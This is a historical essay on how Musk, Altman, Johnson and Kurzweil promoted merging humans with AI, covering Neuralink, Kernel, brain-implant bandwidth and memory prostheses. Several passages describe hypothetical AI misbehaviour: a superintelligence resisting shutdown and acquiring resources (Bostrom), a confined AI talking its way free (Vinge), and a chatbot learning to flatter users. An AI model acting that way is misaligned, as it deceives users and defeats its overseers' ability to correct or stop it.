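# How technology leaders returned to the idea of merging humans with AI, 2016 to 2025

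## The idea of merging with machines before 2016

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) means any lasting union of human minds with AI. It ranges from relying on software all day, to having an implant that links the brain to a computer, to mind uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer in the hope that the person continues there.

The idea of merging humans with machines is decades old, but from 2016 several technology leaders presented it as urgent, arguing that humans would have to merge with AI or fall behind it. The most prominent were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI; Bryan Johnson, founder of the brain-device company Kernel; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had been forecasting a merger for years. They did not all mean the same thing by it. They sometimes described merging as protection against dangerous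 AI and sometimes as the next stage of evolution, and it is often hard to tell which they meant.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Most talk of merging with machines stems from a worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how it might arrive, in a passage that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than humans can. Its successors would be better still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human thought far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under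 control."

That condition is close to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users actually want. Engineers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system to do well on something they can measure. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval, for example, may learn to flatter them, which is a nuisance. The same kind of error could be irreversible in a superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goal will usually do better at that goal if nobody switches it off, and a superintelligence may be able to stop people from doing so.

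People could refuse to build such a machine, or try to build one that shares their goals. Merging with it seems to avoid both options, which is a large part of the idea's appeal. The idea is to make humans faster and stronger so they can keep up with the machine, and to make the machine part of somebody who already has human goals so that it doesn't pursue separate ones.

### From symbiosis to the Singularity

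In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a more modest union that involved no surgery. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other, and he hoped that human brains and computers would soon work together as closely. He wanted computers that many people could share at once, with better memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment.

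Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, though he knew that a sample of one was inadequate. He found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by plotting graphs, hunting for information and converting other people's measurements into a form he could compare. A machine could do most of this preparation, while the human partner would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

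Licklider saw the partnership between humans and computers as temporary. Rather than argue with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would be solving significant military problems by 1980. Licklider reckoned that this would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

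By 1993 Vinge expected a shorter interim, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He saw several possible routes to it besides a standalone AI. Computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, biologists might improve the brain, or interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was probably an easier route than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

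Vinge turned to amplifying human intelligence after rejecting the alternatives. He argued that banning the technology would only guarantee that someone else developed it first. He thought confinement would also fail, and compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years to the prisoner, that person could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would also make it less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

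Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the clearly safer path, but he admitted that he could not show it. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite." Vinge's own, more fundamental objection was that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one grown around "fang and talon." The case for merging as a safety measure usually assumes that human goals are the safe ones, and Vinge, though sympathetic to the project, recognized in 1993 that this assumption needs an argument.

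His most extravagant hope was still that humans "would become their own successors" and that anyone who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly. But he wondered how much sympathy a mind could have, after thousands of years of growth, for the person it began as.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set a timetable for the merger that Vinge had offered as an option. Kurzweil argued that the power of information technology doubles about every year, while that of the biological brain stays roughly constant. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside the neurons. If the artificial part of a person's thinking starts at a thousandth of the biological part and doubles yearly, it overtakes the biological part in ten years,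 and Kurzweil expected it to predominate in the 2030s. He put the Singularity itself in 2045, a date he kept in his 2024 sequel, as The New Republic's *The Prophet* notes. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he made the merger of technology and human intelligence the fifth of six stages in the evolution of the universe, and he insisted that nothing human would be lost: "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological."

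Kurzweil briefly addressed the possibility of hostile AI. Asked in a question-and-answer text on the book what would protect people from a pathological AI, he replied that only a still more intelligent AI could. His fuller answer, in the book itself, was that people would merge with AI. They will carry it in their bodies and brains, he wrote, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) asked, "But which of us?" and answered that the wealthy and powerful would come first. He added that the same reasoning would excuse leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since "we" build and control those as well.

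Kurzweil answered concerns about unequal access by pointing to falling prices. He argued that new technology starts out expensive and bad, then becomes cheap and good, and he expected the lag between rich and poor users to shrink from a decade to two or three years by about 2025. But by his own figures capability doubles every year, so someone two or three years behind would still have only a quarter to an eighth of the leaders' power, and what the leaders do with that advantage may not be reversible.

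### What brain implants could do by 2015

The hardware was far from making any of this possible. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, and links it to a computer. Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (Mokienko, 2024) describes how software then filters the recording, extracts the useful features and decodes them into a command that an external device carries out. Electrodes on the scalp don't require surgery, but only electrodes inside the cortex can distinguish the signals of single neurons.

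Grey Walter, working in Britain in 1963, was probably the first person to use human brain signals to control a device. His patients already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. He asked them to change the slides on a projector by pressing a button, but the button was a dummy, and the amplified brain signal changed the slides. The patients were surprised that the slides changed before they pressed the button.

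Serious clinical work came much later. In 2004 and 2005 the BrainGate project, an American research programme, gave two men with spinal cord injuries brain implants, each with 100 silicon electrodes 1.5 millimetres long on a base four millimetres square. The men had been paralysed for years, but their neurons still fired when they tried to move, and they could use these signals to move a cursor, open e-mail and control a television. In an experiment published in 2012, a woman paralysed by a stroke 15 years earlier used a robotic arm to bring coffee to her mouth in four of six attempts. By 2015 another patient was controlling a robotic arm with ten independent directions of movement.

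For merger the more telling figure is bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine each second. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, measured it with a deliberately strict formula. A person picks targets on a screen that shows *N* of them, and each wrong choice cancels a right one:

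$$\text{bits per second} = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\times(\text{correct choices}-\text{wrong choices})}{\text{seconds}}$$

Eight targets and a net rate of one correct choice per second give 2.8 bits per second. The best earlier result that Pandarinath and colleagues could find, published in 2015, was 0.93 bits per second. The best earlier typing rate without word prediction was 9.4 correct characters a minute, or just under two words. Able-bodied people type 12 to 19 words a minute on a smartphone and speak at 90 to 170.

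Vinge had written in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and the field had still reached only about a hundredth of that rate. The patients' gains also all restored abilities that injury or disease had taken away. The merger Kurzweil described needs augmentation, which adds abilities that healthy people lack. Vinge had thought augmentation would be far harder, because the new connection has to be added on top of the paths the brain already uses.

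Implants for restoring lost abilities have improved considerably since 2015. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in 2026, describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who used his implant at home for nearly two years and averaged 56 words a minute, which nobody had come close to demonstrating in 2015.

### The turn to risk

Technology leaders, meanwhile, had moved on from discussing merger. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how an intelligence explosion might go wrong. Its argument rested mainly on two claims. The first was that an AI's intelligence has little bearing on its goals, so a very intelligent system could pursue a worthless goal. The second was that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so even a system with a worthless goal could kill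 people who stood in its way. Bostrom also discussed brain implants, but doubted that they would improve human abilities much.

Most of these ideas were familiar to those who had read Good or Vinge, but Bostrom's book brought them to a new audience. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he also praised the book. That December the two men helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. The book was not the only reason for this, but it gave them a shared vocabulary. Kurzweil had presented merging with machines as humanity's future, but anyone who raised the idea with Bostrom's readers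 would also have to explain how it addressed the danger from AI.

### Three readings of merger talk

There are three things a speaker might be claiming, and each has a test.

1. *Merger as solution.* Merging removes the danger, because AI is no longer a separate agent with goals of its own. Does the speaker say that the danger disappears?
2. *Merger as hedge.* Merging improves people's position if AI turns out misaligned, or if a few people control it, but does not make AI safe. Does the speaker say only that people's odds improve?
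3. *Merger as succession.* Merged or digital beings take the place of present-day humans, as their descendants. Does the speaker accept that replacement?

A statement can pass more than one test. Succession is compatible with either solution or hedge, since a person can believe that merging makes AI safe and also that nobody recognisably human will remain afterwards. Merging can be both a solution and a hedge only if the dangers are different. For example, someone might believe that merging eliminates the threat from a rival AI but only improves the odds against whichever company makes the implants.

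Licklider passes none of the tests. He named no danger, and he conceded only that machines would one day think better than people, not that they would replace them. Vinge looked for a solution and reported that he had not found one. His remark that amplification "may give us more options" is a weak hedge. His hope that humans would become their own successors counts as succession, though a milder form, because he expected unaltered people to remain.

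Kurzweil's position is harder to classify. He granted that there is no absolute protection against strong AI and that his strategy was not foolproof, so on a strict reading he was offering a hedge, although "It will be us," from the same chapter, sounds like a solution. He would probably also have rejected the word "replacement." He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs," but Kurzweil himself claimed that the heirs would still be us. In *The Six Epochs*, however, most of the intelligence in this human civilisation is no longer biological, and the people who stay as they are live on as a "revered biological legacy" whose wishes take up a trivial part of the civilisation's attention.

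## Elon Musk's case for Neuralink, 2016 and 2017

In June 2016, Elon Musk told technology executives at the Code Conference, held in California by the news site Recode, that people would need a digital layer in their brains to avoid becoming AI's pets. He expected AI to become so much more intelligent than humans that even a benign AI would look after people the way people look after animals. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat," he said, as ScienceAlert reported. He thought the best solution was probably to add AI to the brain.

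Musk based his proposal on a simple picture of the brain, in which the limbic system produces urges and emotions such as hunger and fear, and the cortex reasons and plans. He wanted to add a third, digital layer "above the cortex," as Digital Trends quoted him, which would work with the cortex as the cortex already works with the limbic system. He thought phones and laptops already gave people part of this layer and made them cyborgs of a kind, but people could use it only by typing and talking.

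Musk called the missing connection a "neural lace," a term from Iain M. Banks's science fiction for a fine mesh that grows into the brain and links it to computers. He said that fitting one need not involve "chopping your skull off," because it could go in through the jugular vein, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*. The idea had a small basis in laboratory work. The year before, a team that included Charles Lieber of Harvard had injected an electronic mesh into the brains of mice, though Lieber himself said that "we have to walk before we can run."

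The other executives at the conference mostly talked about products. Sundar Pichai of Google discussed voice recognition, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had a thousand people working on a home assistant. One attendee told Reuters that Musk had shifted people's attention from next year's releases to whether someone who is part computer is still human, according to Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Musk did not commit to building anything. According to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*, he said that somebody had to do it, and that he probably should if nobody else did.

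### From a remark to a company

Neuralink registered in California as a "medical research" company the following month, and a trademark application followed in October, according to GeekWire. Musk kept hinting at the subject in public without announcing the company. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 27 March 2017. According to a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, published in Fortune as *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017), Musk planned to pay for most of the venture himself, and the electrodes it hoped to implant might one day "upload and download thoughts." The next morning Musk confirmed the company's name on Twitter but little else, according to WGBH's *Elon Musk Seen Targeting Human Computer Link In New Venture* (2017). He referred people to a forthcoming post on Wait But Why, Tim Urban's blog of very long illustrated essays, for the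 details.

Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 38,000-word post published in April 2017, remains the fullest statement of why Musk started the company. Tim Urban interviewed Musk and the seven other members of the founding team for it. In Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, he later told the critic Virginia Heffernan that he took no money and that the company read his draft only to catch errors and trade secrets. But he also said that he probably would not have written about Neuralink if he had meant to be very critical of it. The post is therefore a much better guide to what Musk thought than to whether he was right.

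The company's first plans were medical. Musk told Urban that he wanted a product for severe brain injuries, such as those caused by strokes, on the market in about four years. Urban explained this as Musk's usual method. SpaceX pays for its experiments by launching satellites, and Neuralink would likewise sell patients devices to restore lost abilities while its engineers looked for the breakthrough that would start a whole industry. The sales would fund work on augmentation, which was the plan's purpose.

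Musk said he had met more than a thousand people to put the team together. Its members came from chip design, materials science and neuroscience, and two had left tenured university posts. One of the two, Flip Sabes of the University of California, San Francisco, told Urban that engineers can learn to read signals from neurons without understanding how the neurons produce them, which suggested that the project need not wait for a science of the brain. The BrainGate patients of 2004 and 2005 are some evidence for this, since they moved cursors with signals that nobody could fully explain. Thoughts are much harder to decode than cursor movements, however, and Urban acknowledged that software able to interpret a million neurons at once would require a large advance in machine learning.

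### Why Musk gave up on stopping superintelligence

In a 2015 interview, Urban had asked Musk whether he would ever join the effort to build superintelligent AI. Musk replied that "we shouldn't build it." When Urban said that making something smarter than yourself seemed like a basic Darwinian error, Musk joked that humanity would win the Darwin Award, a mock prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool through stupidity.

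By 2017 his answer had changed. He told Urban that he had tried for quite a while to warn people about AI, but "it was clearly having no impact," so the remaining option was to help develop it in a way that turned out well. He probably changed his mind sooner than the two interviews suggest, since he helped launch OpenAI in December 2015.

The belief that superintelligence is coming regardless also lowered the standard that a plan for AI had to meet. The plan only had to beat the alternatives, whereas someone who believes the world can still decline to build superintelligence will want strong evidence that a proposed safeguard works. Musk defended merging by comparing it with the alternatives. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Altman asked him what a good future with AI would look like. Musk said he was making a prediction and not advocating anything. He called his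 answer the best of the alternatives he could think of, and allowed that somebody else might come up with a better one.

### The argument of April 2017

Musk made his case to Urban over several conversations. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to prevent it.
2. Two things could then go badly wrong. A small group could monopolise the power of AI, or an AI could go rogue.
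3. People pass information to computers too slowly for the two to become integrated.
4. An AI that stays separate from people is "other," and so more likely to turn on them.
5. A fast enough link to the brain would make the AI part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system are both part of the person now.
6. If everyone who wants such a link can have one, billions of human-AI pairs will decide the future together.

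Musk supported the first claim with the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, and about a year later it was beating fifty of the best players every time. Musk thought AI would move on to games with more possible moves, and eventually to the real world, which has the most.

The rest of Musk's argument deals with two separate worries. His claims about slow output, otherness and the fast link are about what an AI would want, while those about monopoly and billions of pairs are about which people would hold power. He moved between the two quickly, often within a sentence, which makes it easy to think that one device would address both.

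### What the AI would want

Musk asked Urban how to ensure that separate and vastly more intelligent AIs would not have "optimization functions" contrary to humanity's interests. An optimization function is the quantity that a system works to increase, so Musk was describing the alignment problem in engineering terms. Researchers usually respond by looking for better goals to give the system, or better ways of giving them. Musk instead proposed removing the separation by merging humans with AI.

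Musk's argument began with how slowly people communicate with machines. If a person needs a minute to type an instruction that an AI could carry out in a thousandth of a second, the AI will spend nearly all its time without instructions. Musk said it would "go by itself" because people are "too slow to talk to." This part of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of the self, and it is plausible, since office staff also stop consulting a manager who takes a week to reply.

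Musk then made a much bolder claim, that with a fast enough link the AI would become part of people rather than a thing they consult. In his words, "it's you." Urban explained this by comparing the AI to the limbic system. People say "I'm hungry," not "my limbic system is hungry," and in the same way someone whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it." A disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds. Urban admitted that he could not hold on to the idea for long. It suddenly made sense to him one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both. He wrote that he sometimes believed it himself and sometimes was taking Musk's word for it.

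The comparison with the cortex is attractive because the cortex spends much of its effort satisfying the urges of the simpler limbic system. If AI served the cortex in the same way, it would keep working for what a person wants despite being far more intelligent than that person. Musk told Altman that the cortex and the limbic system occasionally disagree but generally get along, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either.

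But they get along for reasons that have little to do with how fast they exchange signals. They grew in the same body, and they survive or die together. The AI Urban described would run in the cloud, on computers that could keep running without the person connected to them. Musk needed another reason to think that a fast connection would also give the AI a person's goals, but he offered Urban only the comparison.

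Even if merging worked, an AI that fully adopted its owner's goals would sometimes adopt terrible ones. A writer for Elektor Magazine concluded from an earlier version of Musk's idea that AI developed as part of people would be as good and as bad for humanity as people are now for each other. Vinge had raised much the same worry in 1993. Musk did not claim that merging would make anyone kinder, so his answer to this worry lay in the other half of his argument, which was about power.

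### Four bits a second

In February 2017, Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that merging humans with machines was "mostly about the bandwidth." According to The Independent's *Elon Musk*, he said computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten.

A short calculation shows why the human figure is so small. A typist who does 40 words a minute, at about six characters a word including the space, produces 240 characters a minute, or four a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. But English is predictable. After a "q" the next letter is almost always "u," and a reader who sees "tomorro" learns nothing from the "w." A common estimate, which allows for all this predictability, is about one bit per character:

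$$\frac{40 \text{ words} \times 6 \text{ characters per word}}{60 \text{ seconds}} \times 1 \text{ bit per character} = 4 \text{ bits per second}$$

By the same measure, Musk's figure of ten bits per second for a phone is high, since a person would have to type 100 words a minute to reach it. Speech, at 90 to 170 words a minute, carries roughly nine to seventeen bits per second. These differences matter little compared with a trillion bits per second.

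Musk emphasized output because information already enters the brain fairly quickly through the eyes. Output is much slower, and he thought it had recently become slower still, since people who used to type with ten fingers now used two thumbs. He also thought that information is lost when people put thoughts into words, because the speaker has to compress the thought and the listener has to rebuild it by guessing what the speaker had in mind. For example, someone can picture a bouquet of flowers in an instant, but even a long description gives the listener only an approximation. Musk said that two people with brain interfaces could send each other the concept uncompressed, in a kind of "consensual telepathy."

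Urban's post also includes a chart by Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist who works on brain interfaces, that compares the speed of different parts of the nervous system and lists thinking at 30 bits per second. If that figure is right, even a perfect link would transmit only seven or eight times as much as a keyboard, while Musk hoped for an improvement of "many orders of magnitude," each a factor of ten. He could reply that the bouquet shows the head holds far more than 30 bits per second suggests. That depends on how much of a mental picture is really there to send, and he gave Urban no way to measure it.

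The hardware in 2017 was a more immediate obstacle. Existing implants could record about 500 neurons at once, and Neuralink's engineers thought a million could change the world. Reaching a million would take about eleven doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had studied fifty years of recordings and found that the maximum number of neurons recorded at once doubled about every 7.4 years. Urban calculated that the field would reach a million near the end of the century at that pace, or in 2034 if it matched computer chips, which he took to double every 18 months. A million electrodes of the existing kind would also be the size of a baseball.

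The difference between those dates matters because Musk's case depended on timing. He told Urban that he did not want digital superintelligence to arrive too far ahead of a merged interface. When Urban asked why he had not gone into genetics, Musk said that a human takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time." He expected people with no disability to be using brain interfaces in eight to ten years, while the engineer and novelist Ramez Naam told Urban that it might take fifty. Neuralink therefore had to beat the historical trend by a wide margin for its device to arrive in time for Musk's purpose.

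### Who would hold the power

The worry about monopoly was older than Neuralink. Musk was already describing a kind of merger when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Altman at the launch of OpenAI in December 2015. In the part of the interview that Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reprints, Musk said he wanted each person to be "essentially symbiotic with AI," and contrasted this with a large central intelligence that is "kind of an other." He didn't mention surgery, and his examples were email, social media and phone apps, which people already treat as extensions of themselves. The word "other" and the idea of an extension of the self both came back in April 2017, with a brain implant in place of the apps.

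Altman told Levy that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad actor better than one enormously powerful AI would, just as the good majority of people together contain the few who are not good. Musk made a similar argument, telling Urban that a world in which everyone came from Superman's home planet, Krypton, would be fine, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious problem.

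OpenAI's role was to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. As Urban described the plan, the laboratory would publish its discoveries so that thousands of groups would be close to building powerful AI by the time the first one succeeded. Urban conceded that people with bad intentions would also read what it published, which he called a serious concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* makes the objection through a parable about atomic weapons. A country's elites, determined that no government should monopolise the bomb, mail instructions for building one to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. Musk and Altman's reply depends on the idea that one person's AI, unlike a bomb, might defend against another's.

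In September 2016 Musk seemed to regard power as the more urgent of his two worries. He told Altman that he did not expect AI to develop a will of its own right away. He was more afraid that somebody would use it badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it from whoever had built it. He said that OpenAI would help by spreading the technology, but that this had to be combined with a high-bandwidth interface to the cortex. In another talk, according to Big Think, he said that a good future would most likely need both a direct neural interface and the "democratization of AI."

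Musk had good reason to want both OpenAI and Neuralink. If only OpenAI had succeeded, many people would have owned powerful AIs, any of which might still have gone rogue. Success for Neuralink alone might have given the first people with implants the monopoly he feared. The plan works only if implants become as common as AI, which is why Musk kept adding the condition that anyone who wanted one could have it. He thought a machine would eventually do the surgery, much as one already does laser eye surgery. Urban expected the first customers to be rich and prices to fall afterwards, as they had for mobile phones.

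Some people would still get the device before others. If the AI layer is as powerful as Musk supposed, those first users could have enough time to make their advantage permanent.

### How much Musk claimed for the plan

Musk made his strongest claim in September 2016, when he told Altman that if people merged with AI, and the technology became available to anyone who wanted it, "then we solve the control problem as well." The control problem was Nick Bostrom's name for the question of how people could keep control of a superintelligence. But Musk explained that nobody would have to fear "some evil dictator AI," since "we are the AI, collectively." He had just been talking about dictators who steal AI, so he may have been thinking of human tyrants as much as of machines with goals of their own.

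Five months later in Dubai, Musk qualified his claim, saying that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The usefulness problem was that people would have nothing left to contribute once machines did everything better. This differs from the two dangers he later described to Urban, because people could be useless even if AI were perfectly safe and belonged to everyone.

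By April 2017 Musk was again claiming less. Urban doubted the scheme because even a whole-brain interface might not change enough. Computers would still think vastly faster than the people they were joined to, so he didn't see why the two would become integrated. Musk's own figures support the doubt. If an implant multiplied a typist's four bits per second by a million, a computer running at a trillion bits per second would still be 250,000 times faster. Musk did not dispute the gap, but he said that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better. "Does it solve all problems? No. But is it directionally correct? Yes." He asked why people would choose any other direction if they were going to go in one.

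This argument supports merging with AI as a hedge. Someone can accept all of it and still expect merged humans to lose control, only a little later or a little less often. It also assumes that the alternatives are worse, and Musk had set aside the most obvious one, not building superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody had listened to him.

Overall, Musk's statements in 2016 and 2017 fit the hedge reading slightly more than the solution reading. His September 2016 remark passes the test for a solution, at least where dictators are concerned. The explanation he gave Urban also has the form of a solution, because an AI that really was part of a person could not turn on that person as a rival, but his confidence that this would hold in practice had changed. On the question of power, he offered a hedge throughout his talks with Urban. A billion Supermen would restrain one another, but some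 would still do harm, and Urban described people only as "less vulnerable", never as safe.

Musk's case shows little sign of succession, because he wanted people to stay in charge. He came closest to it when he described who would govern. He told Urban that the future would be in the hands of billions of "human-AI symbiotes" who would make decisions collectively, and he assigned no role to anyone who turned the implant down. He had told Urban that people would either merge with AI or end up useless, perhaps like a house cat, and then added that "a house cat's a good outcome, by the way."

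## Kernel and other companies meant to keep people competitive with AI, 2016 to 2021

By Bryan Johnson's account, Musk considered joining Johnson's brain-implant company, Kernel, before starting Neuralink. Johnson made a simpler argument than Musk, sounded less frightened, and said little about rogue machines. He thought that AI was improving quickly while the human brain was hardly improving, and that somebody should be working on the brain.

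Johnson sold his payments company, Braintree, for $800 million in 2013, then called about 200 people who were doing "something audacious" to ask how they had chosen it. In an August 2016 Washington Post story, reprinted by IOL, he said that human intelligence is "landlocked in relationship to artificial intelligence" and limited by the decay of the body and brain. Later that year he committed $100 million to Kernel. In his announcement, Lifeboat Foundation's *Kernel's Quest to Enhance Human Intelligence*, he called the opportunity "time sensitive" and promised an implant that would make people more intelligent.

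Kernel's website in September 2016 used the abbreviation "HI" for human intelligence, as a counterpart to AI. The company expected HI to become partly artificial. It called the advanced intelligence of the future "a collaboration between the natural and the artificial," in which people would "maintain and expand our authorial power." Johnson therefore wanted humans to merge with AI through implants and still decide what happened.

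Like Musk, he planned to start with patients. He told a neurotechnology conference in 2016 that the tools for repairing brains "may also enable us to enhance our brains," according to Neurotech Reports' *Building Better Brains* (2017). Kernel's first such tool came from Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California who had worked on it for over two decades. Berger became Kernel's chief science officer.

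### Berger's memory prosthesis

Berger's device is for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1, and injury or disease can break the connection. To bridge the gap, electrodes record the pulses of neurons in CA3. A mathematical model, fitted to earlier recordings, predicts the pulses a healthy CA1 would produce in response, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 in that pattern. The model only relates inputs to outputs, so nobody has to know what the memory is about.

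Berger's team chemically damaged the connection in rats and gave the animals a memory task. Rats with the device succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and rats without it less than 50 percent, according to *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field.

The first human trial, published in 2018, had eight patients. The 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* reports that the patients' performance on a memory test improved by about 35 percent, but that nobody has yet established how general the effect is.

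Berger and his collaborators later tried something closer to writing a particular memory. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with fourteen epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the electrodes recorded their neurons. For each patient, the team computed a fixed pattern of pulses for each category, leaving out whatever the categories had in common. In a second session, the team delivered the matching pattern for four seconds as a picture appeared, and later tested whether the patient recognised the picture.

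Stimulation made a significant difference in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, helping in roughly 15 percent and doing harm in 7 or 8 percent. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it made a significant difference in 37.9 percent of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline.

Nearly all of the improvement came from that last group. Seven of the fourteen patients had intact memories, and they gained almost nothing. This is encouraging for a treatment but awkward for Kernel's larger plan, which needed a device that also worked on healthy people. The sample was small, and Roeder and colleagues admit that their patterns were not very accurate, so a better version might still help healthy people. But the evidence from humans so far is stronger for restoring impaired memory than for enhancing healthy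 memory.

### From implants to helmets

In February 2017, before any of these human results were available, Johnson announced in *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces* that Kernel was buying the clinical programme of Kendall Research Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kernel's first priority was now a general interface that could record much more of the brain's activity and help with many diseases. Johnson did not mention Berger. He said one of his new colleagues would look for "less invasive approaches."

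Johnson then gave up implants, and explained why in the 2021 *Bryan Johnson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had got to know people at two companies that had brought implants to patients, one for blindness and one for epilepsy. They had expected to need seven years and $100 million, but had needed fifteen years and three or four times the money. A veteran neurosurgeon also told him that a technology that changes everything comes along about every fifteen years, and that the next one probably already existed. An implant might therefore be obsolete by the time it was ready. Johnson said he had never really wanted to build one but had seen no other option. He acknowledged that Musk might still turn out to have made the better choice.

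Kernel announced two devices in May 2020 that measure brain activity from outside the skull. Flux detects the faint magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. Flow shines near-infrared laser light through the skull and measures the light that returns. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood, so the returning light shows roughly where the brain is working. The Flow helmet that Fridman wore had 52 modules, each with one laser and six sensors.

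Johnson compared the options to watching a film: Flow shows the whole screen blurred, Flux shows the whole screen sharply, and Neuralink shows one small circle of it in the finest detail. As a demonstration, Kernel reported that its technology could tell which snippet of speech a person was listening to, with 100 percent accuracy, after a few seconds. That is impressive through an intact skull, but recognising a recording someone is hearing is much easier than reading their own thoughts.

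Neither helmet sends anything into the brain. Kernel had set out to make people more intelligent and was now selling measuring instruments. Johnson told Fridman that this is the better way to think of brain interfaces, and that people wrongly see them as a way to control things, such as a cursor. Measurements might help someone sleep better or help a doctor choose a treatment for depression, but they don't add thinking power.

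Investors wanted to know what people would use the helmet for. Johnson spoke to 228 of them for his first outside round, and one agreed to invest. His staff had no answer either, and they deliberately avoided guessing. When a meeting drifted towards possible uses, somebody would call out "human intuition alert." They hoped other people would find uses once enough helmets were in circulation. By July 2020, when Kernel announced $53 million from outside investors, Johnson had put in $54 million himself, a little over half of what he had pledged.

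Johnson still said he wanted to advance human intelligence. He told a conference in 2020 that building non-surgical devices was his "largest opinion change" in four years, and he thought this was right for Kernel "at this point in time" (Neurotech Reports, *Neurotech for the Rest of Us*, 2020).

### Johnson's turn to longevity

By the time he spoke to Fridman, Johnson was running a second experiment on his own body. Every 90 days he measured more than 200 biomarkers, such as cholesterol, and let the results alone determine what he ate. He said he had "fired" his mind from choosing his food because it chose badly when tired or unhappy. He called this "goal alignment within Brian" and pictured his liver and other organs as having wishes that the data could finally express.

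He saw this as part of the same project as Kernel. He said brain interfaces excited him because they offered the chance to do "the same thing for my brain" and stop relying on his conscious mind for decisions. The outline of a September 2022 interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *Elon Musk's NEURALINK vs Bryan Johnson's KERNEL (No Surgery)*, lists his anti-ageing programme, Project Blueprint, next to the Kernel helmet. By July 2023 he was spending about $2 million a year to slow his ageing, and he gave Fortune four principles for life. The first was "Don't die" and the last was "Don't underestimate aligning with AI."

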